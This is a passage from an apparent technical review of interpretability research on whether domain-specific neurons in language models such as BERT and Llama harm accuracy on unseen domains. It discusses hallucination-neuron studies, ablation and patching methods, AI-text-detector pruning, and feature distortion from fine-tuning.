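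Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it considerably. With two ordinary documents for every fine-tuning document, the text produced by adding the difference was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than normal output was. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The same mixing could provide a further control for BERT, but the mixed and unmixed models should reach similar accuracy on the training domains before anyone compares their neurons. Otherwise, a weaker domain preference might only mean that the model had learned less.

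## Whether domain-specific neurons go with failure on unseen domains

A domain-specific neuron could lower accuracy on an unseen domain by responding to a cue whose meaning has changed there, or by failing to activate and leaving the model without evidence its predictions depended on. It could also be harmless. All three kinds of neuron can have identical activation rates in the training domains, so a specificity score can't be used to tell them apart.

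### How specificity could do harm

Suppose a sentiment model's output for a review is

$$g + 2s$$

and the model is right when the output is positive. Here $g$ is the evidence from wording that works in every domain, such as "excellent". The evidence from one domain-specific neuron is $s$, which is 1 when the neuron points to the right answer, 0 when it is silent, and −1 when it points to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning might arrive at a weight of 2 if the neuron's cue was very reliable in the training domain.

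Let $g$ be 0.5. In the training domain, $s$ is 1 and the output is 2.5. If the neuron is silent on an unseen domain, the output falls to 0.5, which is less confident but still correct. If the cue reverses, as "unpredictable" does between car reviews and film reviews, $s$ is −1 and the output is −1.5, which is wrong.

A silent domain-specific neuron causes errors when the general evidence, $g$, is too weak to produce the right answer alone. $g$ can easily stay weak, because once the neuron gives the right answer in training, little error remains for fine-tuning to reduce by improving $g$. If $g$ is −0.2, the output is 1.8 in the training domain and −0.2 when the neuron is silent.

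In the harmless case, the neuron only registers domain vocabulary and the later layers ignore it, so its weight is 0 instead of 2.

Ablation sets $s$ to 0 and has a different effect in each case:

| Case | Training domain, before and after | Unseen domain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron misfires | 2.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| The neuron is silent and $g$ is 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The neuron is silent and $g$ is −0.2 | 1.8, −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 |
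| The neuron only registers vocabulary | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Switching the neuron off corrects a mistake only in the first row. In the third row, it makes the model fail in the training domain too. Only further training without the neuron could give that model the better general evidence it needs. So pruning the neuron and then retraining might help where ablation alone does not.

A neuron whose cue is sometimes wrong may still be worth keeping. Suppose it is active on every review in the unseen domain, so that $2s$ always outweighs $g$ and the model is right exactly when the cue is. If the general evidence alone gives the right answer on 70% of reviews, removing the neuron helps only if its cue is right on fewer than 70%. If the cue is right on 75%, removing the neuron lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%.

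One could test the link directly by fine-tuning many copies of a model, scoring their neurons on the training domains, and checking whether the copies with more domain-specific neurons lose more accuracy on unseen domains. The copies would need similar accuracy on the training domains, since a model that has learned little may have few specific neurons and also generalise badly. Little of this work has been done, and in 2026 Yan and colleagues described the role of domain-invariant neurons under domain shift as unknown. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from research on other kinds of specialised neuron.

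### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same H-neurons predict false answers in different domains. They asked five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. For each model and dataset, they trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from a small number of neurons, as Gao and colleagues had done. They then tested every classifier on all six datasets.

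They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Below 0.5, the classifier tends to score wrong answers lower than correct ones.

The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the classifiers lost almost 80% of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28% of the classifier's power because they measure from zero. The drop appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear relation to model size.

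| Domain | Form of the answer | AUROC in the same domain | Average AUROC in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free text | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Multiple choice, five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Three sentiment labels | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Multiple choice, four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | Two labels | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code vulnerabilities | Two labels | 0.585 | 0.507 |

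Law and science were a partial exception. Classifiers trained on law averaged 0.698 on science, and those trained on science averaged 0.722 on law. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the results within each domain.

Some pairs scored far below 0.5. On moral judgement, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 in Nemotron-4B, and the classifier trained on law scored 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini. Reversing the law classifier's output would raise its score to 0.744, so its neurons carry information about moral errors, but with the opposite sign. The averages hide such cases. Transfer from law to moral judgement averaged 0.552, but it was 0.779 in Nemotron-4B and 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini.

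Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the neurons reflect which answer the model gave. If a model labels too many actions "wrong" on a two-label moral task, most of its errors will carry that label, so a classifier can score well by detecting the label. The same classifier would score below 0.5 on a dataset where most errors carry the other label. It is plausible because Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the last token cluster by the chosen answer, but Vaddi and Vaddi report no check for this explanation.

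The individual figures are also unstable. Some tests used few answers, with only 26 for moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B. If half of those were wrong, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.11. The figure for finance in the same model is 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness analysis in the appendix. The average within domains hardly changes, from 0.783 in the main results to 0.793 in the appendix, so the general gap is much better supported than any single pair.

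### Whether answer format explains the dispute

Gao and colleagues reported that H-neurons transfer across domains. They trained their classifiers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical ones. Across six models, accuracy on BioASQ was 66.0–75.5%, which was 3 to 12 percentage points lower than on TriviaQA. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons scored 52.8–66.9% on BioASQ. The one clear failure was on a different test, which used questions about invented things. There, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier reached 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

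The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both groups studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The datasets differ more. TriviaQA and BioASQ are both question-answering sets, so the subject changes while the task stays much the same. Vaddi and Vaddi changed the subject, the task and the form of the answer together, and Zhou and colleagues found that format alone can change which neurons are most active.

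If differences in format were the main obstacle to transfer, domains with the same format should transfer better to each other. Law and science, the only two multiple-choice sets, have by far the best transfer, with their two results averaging 0.710, compared with 0.576 for the other 18 pairs that don't involve code. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that legal and scientific questions both require structured reasoning, and one pair of domains isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

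Moral judgement and code are the other pair with a shared format, as both use two labels, but transfer between them was poor, at 0.530 and 0.508. This is only weak evidence against the format explanation, because the code classifiers barely worked on code itself. Transfer from general knowledge to moral judgement is harder to explain by format. It averaged 0.634, the best result outside law and science, although general knowledge uses free text and moral judgement uses two labels.

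Later results are also mixed. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested classifiers on TriviaQA, BioASQ and a third question-answering set in Gemma 3 4B, and they did better than guessing in all six transfers from one set to another. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, although the sets of selected neurons only partly overlapped. These results are consistent with a role for task format.

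The results of *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) are harder to explain by format. The paper compares the directions in the hidden state that separate correct from incorrect answers on ARC-Challenge (the science set in Vaddi and Vaddi's study), the biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. ARC-Challenge and MMLU are both multiple-choice, yet most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, and no pair in any of the five models had a cosine similarity above 0.31 (identical directions would have 1). But nearly perpendicular directions can still transfer. In the Gemma model, the ARC-Challenge direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 12.9 percentage points.

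*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) had already found a similar pattern with linear classifiers, which mostly failed on new tasks but transferred within groups of related ones. Sparse classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different dimensions. Format therefore probably explains only part of the dispute over H-neurons. An experiment is still needed that uses legal, scientific and financial questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

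These studies test a classifier on new domains, so they don't show that a language model fails on unseen domains. Vaddi and Vaddi did not fine-tune the language models on one domain and test them on another, and the classifier's AUROC doesn't depend on how many questions a model gets right. A model could answer 90% of both legal and financial questions correctly while a classifier trained to detect its legal errors failed to detect its financial ones. The neurons the classifier uses may not contribute to the errors, since Vaddi and Vaddi found that scaling them hardly changed the error rate.

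### Overlap between task-specific neurons

*Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (Leng and Xiong, 2024) measured how well models generalise. It studied task-specific neurons, mainly in Llama-2-7B, and for each task selected the neurons with the highest activation times gradient. This score doesn't compare tasks, so a neuron that matters equally to all of them can count as "specific" to each.

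Switching off the top 10% reduced average accuracy on six classification tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 84.8%, so the selected neurons matter to the tasks.

In the main experiment, Leng and Xiong trained only the selected neurons and varied the proportion selected. They trained one model on three classification tasks: sentiment in Amazon reviews, whether two questions have the same meaning, and natural language inference. They tested it on the same kinds of task from other datasets, including sentiment in film reviews, and on three tasks that require generated text. They trained a second model on three generation tasks and ran the same tests on it.

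The sentiment test comes close to changing the domain while keeping the task fixed. However, Leng and Xiong averaged its result with those of the other two classification tests, so the main result doesn't isolate it.

As the proportion of trained neurons rose, the neurons for the training tasks overlapped more with those for the test tasks, and performance on the new tasks improved in three of the four combinations. The exception was transfer from classification to generation, where performance stayed near its level before training even as the overlap rose from 12.9% to 100%. Leng and Xiong conclude that overlap is strongly associated with generalisation but doesn't guarantee it.

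Overlap is difficult to interpret because it rises whenever more neurons are selected, reaching 100% if the selection for every task includes all the neurons. Leng and Xiong compared two groups of three tasks. They combined the neurons selected for each group into one set, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The last row below gives the overlap expected if each task's neurons were an independent random sample.

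| Proportion selected per task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification to classification | 20.8% | 53.9% | 84.5% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Classification to generation | 12.9% | 41.6% | 71.5% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Generation to classification | 11.8% | 40.2% | 69.3% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Generation to generation | 21.6% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Random selection | 16% | 49% | 78% | 95% | 100% |

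The rise across each row is almost the same as for random neurons. Training more neurons also lets the model learn more, which could improve its performance on new tasks regardless of overlap. The differences within a column are more informative because tasks of the same type share more neurons than tasks of different types. But to show that sharing neurons helps, a comparison would need to fix the number of trained neurons and vary the overlap.

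Leng and Xiong also report correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 with performance on new tasks, but for the similarity of the neurons' weights rather than the neurons' overlap. They trained six models in full, each on one task. For each of six test tasks, they correlated the models' performance with the similarity between the weights of the neurons for the training task and those for the test task.

Each correlation is based on six points. Rank correlations for the same data were lower, at 0.71 to 0.83. Three of the models had learned classification and three had learned generation. If models do better on their own type of task and also have more similar weights for it, that alone could produce a high correlation.

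### Distortion of pretrained features

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on unseen data even if no neuron is domain-specific. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer, on ten image benchmarks. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data, compared with 83% for linear probing, but only 59% on shifted data, compared with 66%.

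They explained the result with a simple model:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Here $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is the output layer. Fine-tuning changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training inputs. $v$ adapts to the changed features, but on new data it must also work with the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero throughout training. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ both start at 1, and the output layer multiplies it by a single number $v$. Linear probing trains only $v$ and reaches $v = 1$, which is right for both inputs. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. If $v$ starts at about 0.28 and the steps are very small, training ends with $v = 0.8$ and $b_1 = 1.25$. The training error is zero, but $b_2$ is still 1, so an unseen input with $x_1 = 0$ and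 $x_2 = 1$ gives 0.8 when the right answer is 1.

Stopping training early does not solve this problem. To reduce how much the features change, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer first and then the whole model. The features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy improved by one percentage point on data like the training data and by ten on shifted data.

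The same account could apply to BERT, because fine-tuning usually starts with a random output layer. It also fits Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations more on the fine-tuning text than on Wikipedia sentences. But Kumar and colleagues expect the effect only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. In their experiments, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on unseen data when the pretrained features were weaker or the test set was very close to the training set. Two product categories may be too similar for the effect to matter.

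Fine-tuning BERT on product reviews by both methods would help separate the explanations. If training the output layer first improved accuracy on unseen categories but left just as many domain-specific neurons, distortion would be the better explanation. If the number of domain-specific neurons also fell, the result would fit both explanations.

### Neuron states that training rarely covers

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, offered another explanation for why image models fail on unseen domains. A neuron may cause errors when new data put it in a state that was rare in training. The idea comes from software testing, where code that the tests never run is more likely to contain undiscovered faults.

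They define a neuron's state by combining its output with a gradient that reflects its influence on the prediction, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The coverage of a state $z$ is

$$\min\left(\frac{\kappa(z)}{r},\,1\right)$$

where $\kappa(z)$ is the density of training examples at that state and $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. Averaging over all states and neurons gives one score for the model.

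Liu and colleagues calculated this score every 300 steps while training four kinds of network on four image datasets, leaving out one domain each time. Coverage correlated positively with accuracy on the missing domain for every network and dataset, and the rank correlation averaged between 0.41 and 0.66 for the four networks. Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, which is the usual guide for choosing a model, had average correlations between 0.30 and 0.62. Its correlation was higher than that of coverage in only one of the 16 combinations of network and dataset.

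Choosing the checkpoint with the highest coverage improved average accuracy on the missing domain by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The correlations compare checkpoints from the same training run, so coverage and accuracy may both have risen simply because training continued.

Coverage and generality are different properties. A neuron that stays near 0.5 in every domain is perfectly general but covers few states, while one that is silent in three domains and varies widely in the fourth is domain-specific but can cover many more. If rare states cause the failures, it would be a mistake to remove the second neuron for being domain-specific. The misfiring neuron in the $g + 2s$ example is consistent with both explanations, because it is domain-specific and enters a state on the unseen domain that it never had in training.

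### Class selectivity in image networks

Research on image networks has gone further in testing whether selective neurons harm generalisation, though it concerns neurons that are selective for classes, such as cats or lorries, instead of domains. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

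where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over the other classes. A unit averaging 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Researchers trained 200 networks with the same design on the same images. As more units were switched off, the five networks that generalised best kept their accuracy better than the five that generalised worst. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

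These removals could fail to show that information was essential, because removing one unit may do little damage if others carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised its average level. Reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than two percentage points in one network. In another, they could reduce it 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

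*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) tested networks on altered images. Networks trained to be less selective coped better with naturalistic corruptions but worse with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. A later version, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), reports that lower selectivity helped against 14 of 15 types of corruption in a larger network.

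This is the closest parallel to the claim about domain-specific neurons, because it changes selectivity directly and then measures accuracy on data unlike the training data. The same method would work for BERT with domains in place of classes, but the result might differ. Class-selective units carry information about the answer, whereas a unit that distinguishes music reviews from beauty reviews might not affect the sentiment prediction.

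In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive (2023) found that class-selective neurons appear in the first few passes through the training data and then become much less common. Preventing them from forming at that stage seriously disrupted training, but suppressing them later had little effect on final accuracy. If domain-specific neurons follow the same course, those in a fully fine-tuned BERT may be left over from early training. Switching them off after fine-tuning would then reveal little about whether they had helped or harmed the model during training.

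## Switching neurons off to test what they cause

If domain-specific neurons lower accuracy on unseen domains, switching them off in a trained model should raise that accuracy, while switching off other neurons of similar importance should not. Yang and colleagues did not try this on single neurons, so the evidence comes from other tasks and models.

### How to switch a neuron off

Zero ablation sets the neuron's value to 0 on every input. In BERT, doing this before or after GELU has the same effect, because GELU(0) is 0. Mean ablation instead fixes the neuron at its average value over a reference set of texts.

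Whether zero or mean ablation is better depends on the neuron. Suppose a model has four training domains of equal size, and one neuron averages 2 on music reviews and 0 on the others. Zero ablation changes the model only on music reviews. Mean ablation fixes the neuron at 0.5, which adds a small false signal in every domain where it was silent. A second neuron averages 7 on music reviews and 5 on the rest. Setting it to 0 removes a value that later layers receive on every review, which may damage the model in every domain. Its mean of 5.5 is close to normal. Fixing each neuron at its average outside the domain where it is most active, 0 for the first and 5 for the second, works for both.

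Activation patching replaces a neuron's value with its value on a different text, called the donor. The neuron really takes each copied value, but the combination of copied and original values may never occur in practice.

### Matched controls and an unseen domain

Many neurons contribute so little that removing a random handful changes nothing. A fair control therefore matches each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer that has a similar contribution score. Removing several hundred such matched sets, one at a time, shows how much the effect on accuracy varies between sets with similar scores.

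The results belong in a table that shows how switching off each domain's neurons changes accuracy on each tested domain. Here is an invented example for a model fine-tuned on music, beauty and automotive reviews, with changes in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Music | Beauty | Automotive | Film (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | −4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Beauty | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
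| Automotive | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5.0 | +3.0 |
| Matched random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The large drops on the diagonal show that each set of neurons matters to its own domain. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern for languages. But neurons that matter to their own domain don't necessarily harm others, and only the last column tests for harm. In this example, the automotive neurons lower accuracy on film reviews, as a neuron for "unpredictable" would, while the music and beauty neurons do not.

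Zhou and colleagues' ablations in mixture-of-experts models have no equivalent of the film column, because nobody fine-tuned those models on a few chosen domains.

If a researcher tries removing every number of neurons from 1 to 50 and reports the best result on film reviews, some improvement is likely by luck. Choosing the number on a domain used in neither training nor the final test is safer.

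### Confounding neurons in AI-text detectors

Borile and Abrate (2025) ran the experiment closest to this design in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish human-written from AI-written text, using student essays on two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. They then tested it on essays about other topics and on four other datasets, including HC3 (answers to questions) and XSum (news articles). The other essay topics are unseen domains in the narrow sense, while the other datasets also differ in the kind of text and the AI systems used to generate it.

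They looked for "confounding neurons", which respond to the topic of a text rather than to who wrote it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find five keywords for each topic, meaning words that are common in essays on that topic and rare elsewhere.
2. Score all 36,864 feed-forward neurons at those keywords.
3. Rank the neurons separately for human-written and AI-written essays, and keep those near the top of both lists.
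4. Set the highest-scoring neurons to zero one after another, up to 50, and retest the detector each time.

The score is integrated gradients, a refinement of activation times gradient. Instead of using the gradient only at the neuron's actual value $a$, it averages the gradient at $m$ points between zero and $a$:

$$\text{IG} = a \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} F'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,a\right)$$

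Here $F$ is the model's output as a function of this one neuron. As $m$ grows, the result approaches $F(a) - F(0)$, which is the effect of switching the neuron off. Borile and Abrate found that five points were enough.

Step 3 is meant to spare neurons that the detector needs. A neuron that matters at the word "car" only in AI-written essays may help identify the author, while one that matters there in both AI-written and human-written essays is more likely to track the topic. However, this score doesn't compare topics, so a neuron that is influential at every word of every essay could also reach the top of both lists. A confounding neuron therefore need not be domain-specific by any of the scores described earlier.

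In the main example, accuracy on HC3 rose from 76% to 83%. (The paper's text attributes a gain of this size to the unseen essay topics, but its chart and summary table show it on HC3.) Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points on the other three datasets and by 1.7 points on unseen essay topics. The table gives the changes for several versions of the experiment.

| Version | Unseen essay topics | HC3 | XSum |
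|---|---|---|---|
| Two training topics, mean and standard deviation of five runs | +1.96 ± 0.44 | +5.20 ± 2.84 | +4.00 ± 2.68 |
| Four training topics | +1.3 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Automatic topics, each with both kinds of author | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Automatic topics that reveal the author | −1.7 | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| Different score, 10,000 neurons removed | +2.0 | +6.1 | +6.1 |

The five-run result is the best direct evidence that removing a few topic-related neurons can help on unseen domains. The average gain on HC3 is about four times its standard error, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it. The method also worked with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, where the gains on four test sets ranged from 0.1 to 6.15 points. It helped much less when Borile and Abrate trained the detector on two topics from HC3. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on other HC3 topics but by only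 0.6 on the student essays, and it fell by 0.2 on XSum.

The fourth row of the table shows when the method fails. Borile and Abrate used a program that finds topics by grouping words that often occur together. Some of these topics contained almost only human-written or almost only AI-written essays. The neurons that track such a topic also carry evidence about whether a human or an AI wrote the essay, so removing them makes the detector worse. A developer without reliable topic labels would have to check for this before removing any neurons.

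The last row uses a score that is closer to domain-specificity, because it measures how well a neuron's value at the keywords separates one topic from the rest. By this score, almost half of all neurons distinguished the topics well. Borile and Abrate removed 10,000 of these, about 27% of all neurons, and accuracy improved. They don't describe removing 10,000 random neurons for comparison, so the improvement may come from having a smaller network rather than from losing topic information.

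For the smaller sets of up to 50 neurons, they did switch off random neurons, with little effect. They don't report matching these by layer or influence, which matters because the confounding neurons are mostly in early layers and were selected for their influence. A better comparison is with 50 "detection neurons", found by applying the same score at the CLS position. Switching those off lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points, so removing influential neurons doesn't always help. But this control isn't matched by layer either, because nearly all the detection neurons are in the last layers.

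Another possibility is that ablation only shifts the detector's output towards one answer. If the detector labels too many HC3 answers as AI-written, lowering its score on every text would correct some mistakes without making it better at distinguishing human from AI writing. Measuring the area under the ROC curve would settle this, because an equal shift on every text leaves it unchanged, but Borile and Abrate report only accuracy. They also give no rule for choosing how many neurons to remove without looking at the test sets. They conclude that fine-tuning can produce confounding neurons, but they do not look for the same neurons in the base model.

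### Activation patching in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald criticise this approach as observational. They argue that Borile and Abrate identify neurons that hurt generalisation but never test whether a small set of neurons is sufficient to produce an "AI-written" verdict. They are right about the missing test, but switching neurons off and measuring the detector's own accuracy is an intervention, not an observation. The claim about domain-specific neurons requires only that accuracy on unseen domains improves when those neurons are switched off, so it doesn't depend on sufficiency.

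To test sufficiency in their own experiment on BERT's CLS hidden states, they copied values from AI-written texts into human-written ones. They paired each human-written text with 20 random AI-written texts from the same domain, so that the copied values would not bring in a different subject. Copying the selected dimensions flipped 1–8% of their probe's verdicts. Copying them in the other direction, from human-written texts into AI-written ones, flipped 0.65–5.74%, 7 to 12 times as many as copying random dimensions.

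Blicharz and Grunwald edit the stored CLS vectors after BERT has finished running, so these flips are evidence about the probe rather than BERT. Borile and Abrate's intervention is more informative about a working detector because it changes the computation inside the model.

The mean-ablation results are more useful for designing a test of domain-specific neurons. Fixing the selected dimensions at their averages lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 points for five of the six AI systems that had written the texts. For the sixth, Cohere's model, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random dimensions. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the remaining 9,000 or so dimensions carry much of the same information. If domain information in a sentiment model is similarly redundant, ablating a few domain-specific neurons could have no effect even though the model relies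 on that information.

Patching would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could record the values of domain-specific neurons while the model processes a car review, then insert them while it processes a film review with the same sentiment. If the prediction flips, the difference in those neurons is enough to cause an error, whatever information the other neurons carry.

Blicharz and Grunwald also tested their selection on families of AI systems that they had left out when choosing dimensions. With all 9,216 dimensions, the probe was 88.6–99.7% accurate on the left-out family. With only the 91 to 125 dimensions that they had selected consistently from the other families, it was 76.3–93.7% accurate, a drop of 6 to 13 points. This is only weak evidence against the idea that removing the other dimensions helps, because the probe lost about 99% of its inputs, including many that may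 have been useful for every family.

### Pruning influential neurons with ten examples

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, report larger gains from removing neurons. They argue that models develop "domain-specific mechanisms", which give confident answers on one kind of data but do not transfer to others, and that the neurons responsible for these mechanisms are among the most influential in the model.

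For each task, they took ten random examples and applied integrated gradients to the model's top logit, the raw score of its most likely next token. They scaled each neuron's gate weights from zero up to their actual values, so the neuron's score estimates how far the top logit would fall without it. They then went through the layers one at a time, removed the highest-scoring 5% of neurons, then 10%, and so on up to 40%, and kept the version with the best accuracy. The table shows Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy in per cent.

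| Task | Original model | Random pruning | Selected pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 44.90 | 44.10 | 49.68 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 70.52 | 70.51 | 78.12 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 88.63 | 88.65 | 93.54 |
| Balanced COPA (causes and effects) | 70.80 | 66.00 | 74.40 |
| Natural language inference | 63.11 | 63.22 | 63.78 |

Accuracy also rose on all six tasks in each of three newer models, by as much as 10.32 points for Qwen2.5 on a five-way sentiment task.

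These gains hold on new examples, but they come from adapting the model to a known task. The method chooses among 256 candidate versions (32 layers times eight amounts of pruning) by their accuracy on the task. For SST2, the original model got two of its ten examples wrong, while the version pruned in layer 10 got them all right and reduced error on the test set from 11.13% to 6.46%. The test questions come from the same dataset as the ten examples, so none of the results is for an unseen domain. Measuring accuracy also requires labels, so Ali and colleagues' statement that their method does not rely on them is true only of the scores.

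The scores don't identify domain-specific neurons either, because Ali and colleagues never compare a neuron's influence in one domain with its influence in another. A neuron that raises the top logit on every kind of question scores as highly as one that does so only for BoolQ. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that removing high-scoring neurons helps in some layers and hurts in others, where they regard the neurons as essential for reasoning. Their method therefore relies on the search over accuracy, rather than the score, to separate harmful neurons from useful ones. In some tasks the pruned neurons may simply push the model towards the same answer, such as "yes", whatever the question.

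One of the paper's robustness tests is hard to reconcile with its description of the search. When the search used ten BoolQ examples that Llama-3.1-8B already answered correctly, the final accuracy was 85.25%, compared with 82.35% for random examples and 79.81% for examples it had answered wrongly. But the original model has a perfect score on the ten correct examples, so no pruned version can beat it. Either a tie-breaking rule or a separate set of labelled examples must have decided which version to keep. The method section mentions a held-out validation set, but according to other passages, the same ten examples also serve as the validation set.

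As a control, Ali and colleagues also pruned random neurons, which left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy unchanged to two decimal places on four of the six tasks. They do not state how many neurons they removed, from which layer, or whether they searched for the best random version, as they did when pruning selected neurons. If they did not, the control cannot show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of 256 attempts. Choosing the neurons and layer using film reviews, then measuring sentiment accuracy on product reviews, would be a more relevant test of domain-specificity.

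### Neurons that predict errors but do not control them

Neurons can also predict a model's errors without causing them. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether H-neurons cause errors, using a design much like the one in the table of ablated and tested domains. In three models, they multiplied the activations of each domain's H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and asked 200 new questions in each of six domains.

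Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points in the same domain and 0.01 points in other domains. The same-domain change amounts to about seven of 3,600 answers across three models and six domains. Tripling the activations changed the rate by −0.06 points in the same domain and −0.42 points in other domains. None of these effects was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect at any scale tested.

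Vaddi and Vaddi warned that suppressing one domain's H-neurons might increase errors in another domain, because some classifiers scored below 0.5 when transferred. The ablation doesn't support that warning, but because H-neurons are so few, it doesn't rule out an effect from suppressing larger sets. The small number of neurons alone can't explain why the result differs from that for AI-text detectors, which Borile and Abrate improved by removing 20 to 50 neurons, or 0.05–0.14% of the total.

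Gao and colleagues found that scaling H-neurons changed over-compliance, or going along with a user too readily, rather than factual accuracy. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports smaller causal effects than theirs in two Gemma 3 4B models. It did not test whether the intervention had damaged the models' general abilities, and such damage could change behaviour even if the neurons had no specific link to false answers. An ablation study of domain-specific neurons should therefore check that accuracy in the other training domains stays close to its original level.

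In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link between prediction and control in medicine. They tested three medical models and one general one, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of medical questions. Probes detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, but the choice of neurons hardly mattered once a probe used a few hundred. In BioMistral, for example, a probe on 500 random neurons from one layer reached 0.807, compared with the best result of 0.808.

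They then changed the activations of selected neurons in the layer where detection worked best. This moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.019. A control that changed random neurons moved the output by 0.008, two-thirds as much, so the experiment did not establish that the selected neurons have a causal effect specific to hallucination. The difference was 0.0042, with an interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and targeted changes had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

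This result rules out a large advantage for the selected neurons, but not a small one. Some comparisons had fewer than 50 false answers, and Vankadaru and colleagues changed only one layer at a time. If the information is as widely shared between neurons as their detection results suggest, the other layers may retain enough of it for the model to behave as before.

### Removing domain-invariant dimensions

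The opposite experiment removes units that behave alike across domains to see whether the model gets worse. Yan and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B by removing dimensions they call domain-invariant neurons, although their printed definition cannot select any such dimension. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In the sixth-last layer, removing the selected dimensions raised perplexity by 7.99%, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by an average of 0.07% over 300 trials. Over the sixth-last to second-last layers, removing the selected dimensions raised perplexity by between 5.2% and 8.1%.

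The difference looks enormous, but Yan and colleagues do not report matching the two groups of dimensions by activation size. If their code selects dimensions with unusually large values, as suggested earlier, then removing them takes away far more of the hidden state than removing typical ones. This result could therefore occur even if both groups were equally domain-general.

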